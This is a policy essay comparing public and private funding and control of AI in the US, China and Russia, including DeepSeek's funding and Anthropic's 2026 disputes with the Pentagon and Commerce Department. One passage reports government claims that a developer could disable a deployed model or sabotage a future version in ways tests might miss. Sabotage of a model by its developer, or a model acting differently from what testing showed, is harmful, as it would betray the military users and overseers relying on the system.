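The main argument for public research is that it produces ideas that companies later turn into products. CSIS says federal money supported the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, and later helped develop neural networks and language processing. In this view, companies spend too little on early research because competitors can use the results without paying for them.

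Reinforcement learning is a good example. In the late 1970s the US Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts on networks of simple, brain-like units that could learn. Andrew Barto joined it as a young researcher, and Richard Sutton became his student. With further public grants, they developed methods for programs to learn from rewards rather than from correct answers. DeepMind built on this work for the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. OpenAI used the technique to teach language models to follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT in 2022. Reinforcement learning is now a central part of post-training.

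Few companies would have waited almost forty years for those results. But public research may not give a country much of a lead. Barto and Sutton published their methods, so anyone could use them. DeepMind was based in London, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, and Sutton moved to Canada in 2003. The United States benefited most where it also had companies and engineers ready to use the ideas.

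The opposing argument is that companies now fund the research that matters. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in 2017. Researchers also have to test many ideas on a very large model to learn whether they work, and a university team with nine chips can't do that. This argument seems right about the next few years of language models, so a government that wanted a stronger American chatbot by 2028 would gain little from giving professors more grants.

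Companies are less likely to fund research that doesn't help them sell anything. CSIS cites privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. The leading developers now have their own teams working on security and interpretability, so independent testing and alternatives to language models are better examples. A company has little reason to pay for evidence that its product is unsafe. Research on alternatives may turn out to be useless, or it may be as important in the 2050s as reinforcement learning is now.

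Universities also train the people companies hire. CSIS says that public and private research complement each other, but they also compete for researchers, as the 131 departing professors cited by the Commission show. Grants that pay for doctoral students increase the supply of researchers, while those that only help a university match a company's salary offer affect where existing researchers work.

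### Budget decisions in 2026

The Trump administration has called for American dominance in AI while requesting less money for AI research. Its fiscal 2026 request was $2.8 billion including the Pentagon, a third less than agencies had in 2025. NITRD says the drop is partly because agencies usually spend more than the president requests. Congress rejected the deepest cuts and gave the NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, only 3% less than the year before.

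Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the White House proposed in April 2026 a 10% cut to non-defence research for the following year. The NSF would lose 55% of its budget and fund only 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. Its AI research would get $655 million, which is less than in 2025 but about a sixth of the NSF's reduced budget. Trump dismissed all 22 members of the NSF's governing board in April.

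The administration did ask for more money for computers. It requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Energy Department, which would set up several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop. The House spending bill gave that office no money, but it gave the department's existing Office of Science $8.53 billion, slightly more than the White House had requested for both offices together. The House seems to have disagreed with the president mainly about which office should spend the money.

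The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the administration's main programme for using AI in science. The Energy Department is connecting supercomputers, laboratory equipment and government data in one platform, and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The plans include automated laboratories, where robots run experiments and software analyses the results as they arrive.

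In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed 278 research projects and contributions from more than 15 agencies. GovCon Wire reported that universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19. The $5 billion is much less firm than an obligation, since the Pentagon alone expected to provide over $1.3 billion of Genesis funding in fiscal 2027, which had not yet begun.

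Some of the money is also not new. The Energy Department announced its first awards, worth more than $320 million, in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the money for these awards and the next round came from the department's regular budget, and some of it was for work the department was already funding. Congress had added some money in its 2025 budget law, with $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI in nuclear security.

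Companies and other partners have promised Genesis more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Part of this is computing credits and access to AI models, whose dollar value depends on the prices companies set for their own services. Even with these promises, Genesis is far smaller than the Manhattan Project, to which people have compared it. That project cost more than $30 billion in today's dollars.

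The National AI Research Resource is instead meant to give university researchers computers and data they can't afford themselves. It resembles the shared infrastructure the Commission recommended. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, less than a tenth of the price of OpenAI's Abilene campus. The NSF started a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time and software donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The pilot gives academics access to better machines, but it also makes some of the people best placed to test the companies' claims depend on those companies for compute.

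## How China combines state and private money, and where Russia stands

The Chinese government pays for a much larger share of its country's AI than the American government does. Private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States than in China in 2025, but the gap is much smaller in figures that include public money. According to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*, the Chinese investment bank CICC put combined public and private spending on AI "in recent years" at $563 billion in the United States and $165 billion in China, or about 3.4 to 1. The period is vague, but big American technology companies alone outspent their Chinese counterparts six to one in 2025, so public money is probably much of the reason the overall gap is narrower.

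### How public money reaches companies

The best-known channel is the guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that steers capital to industries the government favours. Officials in Beijing rarely choose the companies themselves. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* traces the money from a 100-billion-yuan ($14 billion) venture fund that the Finance Ministry and the state planning agency launched in 2025. The national fund invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private venture capitalists.

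Each layer of funding adds conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review, so they often require a company to invest in their area. Private fund managers use redemption clauses, which require a company to buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a stock market listing date. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include such a clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A company often has only three to five years to produce a return, although a national fund may be willing to wait 15 or 20.

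Founders accept these terms partly because they have few alternatives. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture investment in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. By 2024 state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money going into venture funds.

State banks lend on a larger scale. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's forum that small and medium-sized technology companies owed Chinese banks 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, and that some big banks wanted to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. Most of these companies have nothing to do with AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years. Loans cost the state much less than their face value, however.

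State-owned companies act as both investors and customers. China Mobile, the country's largest phone company, bought a stake in the speech-recognition company iFlytek and agreed to work with it on voice technology and customer support.

Local governments subsidize computing. Shenzhen has offered up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers that companies can use to rent computing power for training models. Some poorer provinces with plentiful electricity have cut power bills for data centres that use Chinese chips, which consume more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

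The government also pays for research in universities and state institutes. The central government's science and technology budget was about 398 billion yuan in 2025, but it also covers fields such as crop breeding and space flight, and Beijing doesn't publish the share for AI.

### What a state fund got for its money in DeepSeek

In January 2025 China's industry and finance ministries set up a 60-billion-yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for AI companies, partly with money from the state's main chip fund. Its best-documented investment is in DeepSeek, which took no outside money before 2026.

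DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in the company's first funding round in June 2026, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Investors had expected the chip fund to lead the round. The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. They and most other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and can't sell for five years.

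Only the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no restriction on selling, according to a report by The Information. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*). The fund paid about 980 million yuan, 郑 (2026) reported for the Hangzhou news site in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Its stake was about 0.28%, according to company records cited in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

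The second round, that autumn, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. The national AI fund invested another billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported from company records that China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money in the investors' partnership, which owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile therefore indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek, several times the national fund's stake, but has no vote.

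At the second round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state investors together own about 5% of DeepSeek. Liang owns about 67.4%, according to an estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). Chinese company law normally requires a two-thirds majority to change a company's articles or merge it with another, so Liang can do either even if the national fund votes against him.

Most Chinese founders have less bargaining power than DeepSeek's. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that the company had more willing investors than it needed, and that most of those who asked for better terms were told they couldn't negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a partnership.

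### What the spending figures cover

| Figure | What it covers | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) | Capital committed to guidance funds in all industries, to the end of 2024 | The funds have not necessarily received or spent it |
| Up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) | Bank of America's forecast of public AI spending in 2025 | Beijing publishes no matching total |
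| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Projected investment in data centres and related infrastructure over five years | The period has several years to run |
| 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | The national AI fund | About 2 billion yuan went to DeepSeek |
| $57 billion | Capital spending by major Chinese technology companies in 2025 | This is an estimate of actual spending |

The 7.7 trillion yuan is the largest figure but the least useful measure of AI spending. It counts the registered capital of 2,178 funds, including some that finance infrastructure in partnership with private companies. Without those funds, the total is 6.44 trillion. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023. If a quarter of the full 7.7 trillion went to AI over two decades, the average would be about $13 billion a year, less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft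 and Meta together plan to spend in an average week in 2026. Annual spending has probably been well above that average in recent years, because the government did not make AI a priority until 2017.

Bank of America's forecast is more useful, but nobody can check its figure for public spending. It predicted that China's big internet companies would spend about $24 billion in 2025. In *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, Lee reports that the investment firm Capital Group puts capital spending by major Chinese technology companies at $57 billion that year and expects $118 billion in 2026. The $57 billion may cover more companies and includes spending on things other than AI, but private investment probably exceeded the forecast. Alibaba's capital spending alone was 67.7 billion yuan between April and June 2026, up 75% from a year earlier.

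Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least 80% of the chips in China's 2-trillion-yuan data-centre plan would be Chinese. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the 2-trillion-yuan figure to January 2025, when officials said that new guidelines would lead to about that much investment in total. The total could therefore include private money. It works out at 400 billion yuan (about $60 billion) a year, compared with the $760 billion that Trivium expects from big American companies in 2026. Bank of America's upper estimate is also 400 billion yuan, and adding the two would probably count many of the same data centres twice.

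The whole national AI fund is smaller than DeepSeek's second funding round. According to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an industry ministry official said in October 2026 only that the fund had invested in good projects. The official did not name the companies or the amounts, although the fund's spending should be the easiest to check.

### Whether state direction beats the market

Among Chinese AI companies that had received both government and private venture money, 71% received the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Supporters of state direction can point to this order, since private investors may see a start-up chosen by a state fund as safer if they can expect the government to keep helping it.

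The figure doesn't show that officials chose well, because it leaves out every company that a state fund backed and private investors then avoided. State investors also provide most of the money for new ventures, so they would often invest first even if they chose at random. A fair test would compare all the companies that state funds backed with similar companies the funds turned down.

DeepSeek, by contrast, took private money first. Liang's hedge fund paid for the early work, and the state invested about 17 months after R1 made the company famous. 陈 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* that many people in the Chinese industry thought DeepSeek had done well because it had no outside investors pressing it to make money. The state still contributed indirectly, through the mostly public universities that trained DeepSeek's researchers.

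The evidence of waste is strongest for data centres. Chinese localities and companies proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the finished sites have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have cancelled more than 100 projects. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in DigiChina's forum that local governments were trying to meet official targets and often ignored whether anyone nearby needed the computing power. The five-year plan of March 2026 gives Beijing more control over where data centres are built, and a national network is supposed to send work to idle sites.

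Developers also duplicated one another's work. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and Robin Li, the head of the internet company Baidu, called the competition a significant waste of computing power. The price war that followed hurt investors, but it helped companies that wanted to use AI by cutting what developers charged for their models by more than 90%.

Wang thinks AI may follow the path of electric cars. Subsidies helped about 500 Chinese electric-car companies start up between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 of them later closed. The survivors became very good at making cheap cars, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. But Chinese carmakers could buy excellent batteries at home, and Chinese AI developers still can't buy enough good chips there.

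The United States may be overbuilding too, but its losses would fall mainly on shareholders and lenders, while taxpayers and state banks would bear more of China's. The evidence supports the claim that state direction can quickly fill an industry with competitors and make its products cheap. It doesn't show that officials are better than private investors at finding companies like DeepSeek.

### The worry that China invests too little

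Some Chinese economists worry less about waste than about underinvestment. An article in Caixin Global argues that AI benefits the whole economy much more than it benefits the companies that build it, so private investors will spend less than would be best for the country. In the United States, stock market enthusiasm makes up for this, because investors finance companies that lose a great deal of money. Chinese investors are more cautious after years of falling property prices, and low wages give companies less reason to automate. The article calls for the government to fill the gap with public money and bank credit, and accepts that some projects will fail.

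Weak demand in China supports this diagnosis but limits how much public funding can help. Foreign sales at InnoLight, a Chinese company that makes optical parts for data centres, grew 210% in the first half of 2026, while its sales in mainland China grew only 8%. Lee points out that public money can pay for a data centre but can't make customers pay to use it. Chinese cloud companies earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home, where few people pay for chatbots.

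Chips are the other difficulty. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target midway through its second round, partly because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising. If Chinese companies are competing for a fixed supply of smuggled and rented chips, more money will mostly raise the price. Extra spending would help more in chipmaking, where the state's main fund has raised 687 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014, though results there will take years. The article is probably right that China invests too little in AI overall, but the leading developers seem to lack chips more than money.

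### How far the state directs the laboratories

The Chinese state owns little of the country's leading AI companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) found that state ownership averaged 6.17% across 15 companies that the government had named as national AI champions. Ten had no state ownership. The camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6%, accounts for nearly half of the average. The list dates from 2017 to 2019, so it leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

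Those figures also miss some of the state's stakes because they mostly cover parent companies. An investment fund controlled by China's internet regulator holds small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, though both parent companies count as zero in the table. These stakes, known as golden shares, are often only 1% of a company but can come with a board seat or a veto over important decisions. The reported terms of the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek include neither.

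Cheng and Lim argue that the state mostly guides private companies through incentives and board members rather than orders. At iFlytek, for example, China Mobile can nominate a member of the committee that advises on strategy and large investments. Their account describes ordinary business well, but the state can also punish a company without owning shares in it, and executives remember this when an official makes a suggestion. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in a campaign that also targeted Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi.

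The state has the most control over what models may say. Companies have to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and test their answers on political subjects. The state also influences which chips companies use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but technical problems forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips for training and delayed the release. If the report is right, the government was willing to slow down the country's best-known AI laboratory to help a Chinese chipmaker.

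The founders seem to have much more freedom over research goals. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Official policy puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy, but state investors still gave the company about 30 billion yuan. The founders could quickly lose this freedom if the leadership decided that advanced AI was a matter of national survival.

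### How civilian companies supply the armed forces

China calls its policy of using civilian technology for defence "military-civil fusion". Xi made it a national strategy in the 2010s, partly because the big state-owned arms companies were slow to adopt new technology. In practice, much of it is ordinary procurement. A military unit publishes a request for translation software or drone controls, for example, and companies bid for the contract.

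CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, about three-quarters were companies with no declared state ownership. The organisations that won the most contracts were still state arms companies and research institutes linked to the military. The notices leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most important weapons, so they are better evidence of how many civilian companies take part than of how much the military depends on them.

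Open-weight models make it harder to distinguish civilian companies from military ones. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model. Norinco could have downloaded the weights without DeepSeek's help, as Chinese army researchers had earlier done with Meta's. An army's use of an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that the developer works for the army.

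In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent and CATL, later DeepSeek's two largest outside investors, to its list of Chinese military companies. Both denied that they belonged on it. An American company can refuse military work and fight the government in court, as Anthropic has done. A Chinese company would find that much harder, because Chinese law requires organisations to support national intelligence work and the courts answer to the Party. Beijing may not need to own much of its laboratories in peacetime because it could demand their help in a war.

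### Why Russia is a military competitor but not a frontier developer

Russia has capable AI engineers but far too few chips to train a frontier system. The Chervonenkis supercomputer, which Yandex built in 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s. That is a small fraction of the chips a frontier project needs, and the A100 is a generation older than the H100. TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia's own factories mostly work at 90 nanometres or coarser, which the leading chipmakers reached in the early 2000s. Traders still get some hardware past the sanctions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, some with Nvidia's best chips.

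Russian developers can still train large models. Sber published the weights of a 702-billion-parameter version of its GigaChat model in November 2025. Other developers start from Chinese models, as T-Bank, a large private bank, did when it built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. At the end of 2024, Putin told the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI. Russia has much more to gain from this cooperation than China, which has better models and can't spare many chips.

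Russia's federal AI programme budgeted about 30 billion roubles for 2021 to 2024, or about $400 million at the time. The country's defence budget for 2025 alone was 13.5 trillion roubles. Companies such as Sber spend more on AI than the government programme does, but far less than the leading American or Chinese companies.

Russia is a serious military competitor because useful battlefield AI can run on a small computer inside a drone. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself using an Nvidia processor in a Chinese-made computer. Russia has built drones in very large numbers and tested them against an opponent that keeps changing its defences. Neither the American nor the Chinese army has that experience. Russia's drones depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so Beijing could probably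 do more than Western sanctions to limit how many Russia builds.

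## Who should fund, own and direct frontier AI in the United States

Private companies pay for nearly all American frontier AI, so the government shares their lead over China only if it can use their systems and influence what they do. Two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far it can do this. In the first, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways the company had ruled out. In the second, the Commerce Department tried to stop foreigners from using the company's newest models.

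### Access, control and ownership

Access is the ability to use an AI system. Control is the ability to decide what the system may do, who else may use it or what its developer builds next. Ownership is legal title to the computers, the model weights or shares in the company. It brings a claim on profits and sometimes a vote.

Ownership, control and access do not always go together. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying with $8.9 billion of grants it had already awarded. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions, so it became a large owner with little control. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The share lets the president veto plant closures and a move of the headquarters but pays no profits, so it gives the government control with almost no ownership. Airbnb has access to Alibaba's Qwen model and a good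 deal of control over its own copy, but no say in what Alibaba builds next.

It is also easier for the government to forbid something than to direct work. An official can block a sale with a letter, but getting a company's engineers to build a good weapon or a safe model takes their cooperation, and threats may drive the best of them to other jobs.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave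 up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

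Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic "hostile", emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

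Hegseth had relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C. The California court suspended the government's measures within weeks. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The two courts' final rulings also conflicted.

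On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, that the First Amendment does not protect such a refusal, and that the Pentagon had given the company a fair chance to respond.

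The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, whereas the law in the Washington case refers to "any person" and also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. An uncooperative American supplier fits the second definition much more easily. Kevin Frazier (2026) still argues, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the appeals court read that definition too broadly, because the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

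The courts also viewed the same events differently. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Lin noted that the executive had made the comment to a software supplier and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement, whatever the company intended.

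The central factual question was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that the company might instead sabotage a future version. That is possible in principle, and tests before installation might miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case for singling out Anthropic depended on distrust of the company's leaders.

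On this evidence, the Pentagon had good reason to choose another supplier but only a weak reason to call Anthropic a saboteur. Judge Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to buy from whomever it liked. The wider boycott would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, while the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million.

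The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. After the August ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other systems by 10 September. It planned to move the rest by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

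Other parts of the government kept talking to Anthropic. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the company's Mythos model. It is hard to believe that officials thought the company was a likely saboteur if they gave its model to an agency that guards military secrets.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, as Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. It did not revive the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which the California ruling had struck down. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic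 PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Permanent residents were exempt. A company that sells subscriptions online rarely knows its customers' citizenship, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

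The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. The legal basis was also odd, because the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a fixed list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to nearly every foreigner.

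Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the technology is "released." Someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that the government's reading of the law is strained.

The best reply is that a foreign developer could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation. But users can also sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on their computers, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as this kind of export. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have created a control category for model weights.

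The department eased the order by letting Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners, and then ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, but the order lasted only 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether it was legal. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear legal process based on technical facts.

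The two disputes suggest that the US government has strong but poorly defined power to stop companies from supplying AI, and much less certain power to make them supply what it wants. It took a frontier system away from customers around the world with one letter, although it owned no part of the company. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to provide an unrestricted Claude, but the Pentagon bought from other companies instead. American companies' lead in AI therefore helps the government deny AI to other countries more than it helps the government get the AI it wants.

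### Leaving development to companies

The case for leaving development to companies and buying their products depends on those companies continuing to spend and on several of them competing for the government's business. The first assumption looks sound for now, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. No Congress is likely to approve anything close to that for AI.

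The best evidence for the second assumption is how quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and most of the classified work had moved within about six months. A buyer with several good suppliers doesn't need to own one of them. Suppliers are also protected if they have other customers, since a company that loses one over a matter of principle can sell to the rest, provided that the government doesn't tell them not to deal with it.

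The main objection is that a supplier can still set limits on a technology the armed forces depend on. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty such limits create. Anthropic replied in March that it did not want a part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". But a usage area can be hard to distinguish from an operation. For instance, officers and company lawyers could easily disagree about whether Ukraine's target-following drones are autonomous.

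Competition makes this problem manageable only while the leading companies' models are about equally good. If one company were a year ahead of the others, the Pentagon would have to choose between accepting that company's terms and using a much weaker system. The government can also buy only what companies decide to sell, and they may keep their strongest models for their own research.

### Public research and shared computers

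Others would leave products to companies but have the government fund more research and shared computers for universities. They assume that companies neglect work they can't sell, such as independent safety tests, and that the country needs experts who don't work for the companies they evaluate. Federal agencies already fund some of this research and computing, including through the Genesis Mission and the National AI Research Resource pilot.

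The UK AI Security Institute ran its December hacking test of OpenAI's models without owning a frontier system. A government with such a team can check a developer's claims before buying or banning a product. If the Commerce Department had published a similar technical assessment in June, outsiders could have judged whether the order against Anthropic addressed a real danger.

Cost is a serious limit. The $2.6 billion proposed for a full National AI Research Resource would buy about 76,000 H100 chips at their release price, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. That many chips could support a great deal of academic research and perhaps one frontier project, but thousands of researchers would have to share them.

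The main objection is that this plan gives the government very little influence over the leading companies. A professor who shows that a model is dangerous still can't stop its release. The researchers may also need the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and a company that dislikes their findings can refuse next time. Congress could solve this by requiring companies to give public testers access. That would increase the government's control without any ownership, but it would go beyond funding research.

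### Publicly owned AI

In a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman made a national-security case for public AI, meaning AI systems that the government builds and runs itself, alongside private ones. They argue that a few powerful companies may overcharge the government, lock it into their products or put commercial interests ahead of national ones. A public developer, they say, would answer to elected officials and employ people who understood the technology well enough to supervise contractors.

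The dispute with Anthropic supports part of this argument, although it happened after the paper appeared. A public laboratory would have no terms of service to enforce against the Pentagon. A private company also decided a military question in 2022, when Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend the coverage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Many people would prefer a government to make such a decision, even if they agreed with Musk's.

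There is also some evidence that public institutions can build a modern language model. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Hospitals and government offices can use a model like that without sending their data to a company. But Apertus has about a fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro and was never a frontier system.

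In a critique of the Vanderbilt paper, Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers at a national laboratory and at Microsoft, doubts that the government could keep up with the speed and scale of commercial AI or compete for the people who know how to build it. The Energy Department announced the contract for El Capitan, the government's fastest supercomputer, in 2019, and the machine took first place in the world ranking in November 2024. The project took more than twice as long as OpenAI's campus in Abilene. El Capitan's roughly 44,000 processors suitable for AI are within the range a frontier project needs, but the machine is also needed for other work.

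Lockwood's argument is stronger against a public frontier laboratory than against public AI in general. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute alone in 2025, almost three times Stanford HAI's count of all federal AI spending in 2024. A public frontier laboratory would need similar funding every year, and Congress could cut it in any of them. A smaller public laboratory could adapt open-weight models for tax offices, courts or classified work, and train its own where existing models were unsuitable. It would give the government an alternative in a dispute with an AI company and help it judge companies' prices.

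Pascal and Sitaraman's argument that a public laboratory would be more accountable depends on the officials in charge. Congress can question the head of a public laboratory and cut its budget, which it can't do to Anthropic. But secret programmes are hard to supervise, and a president could order a public laboratory to build the surveillance tools that Anthropic refused to provide. The laboratory's staff could resign, but they couldn't insist on contract terms as a company can.

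### A Manhattan-style project

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a race to AGI and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the plan would rely more on private companies, and less on a state laboratory, than that comparison suggests. The commission asked Congress to allow long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of others at the factory. Private companies also did much of the original Manhattan Project's work, including DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford. Unlike in ordinary procurement, the government would set one goal and push everyone towards it.

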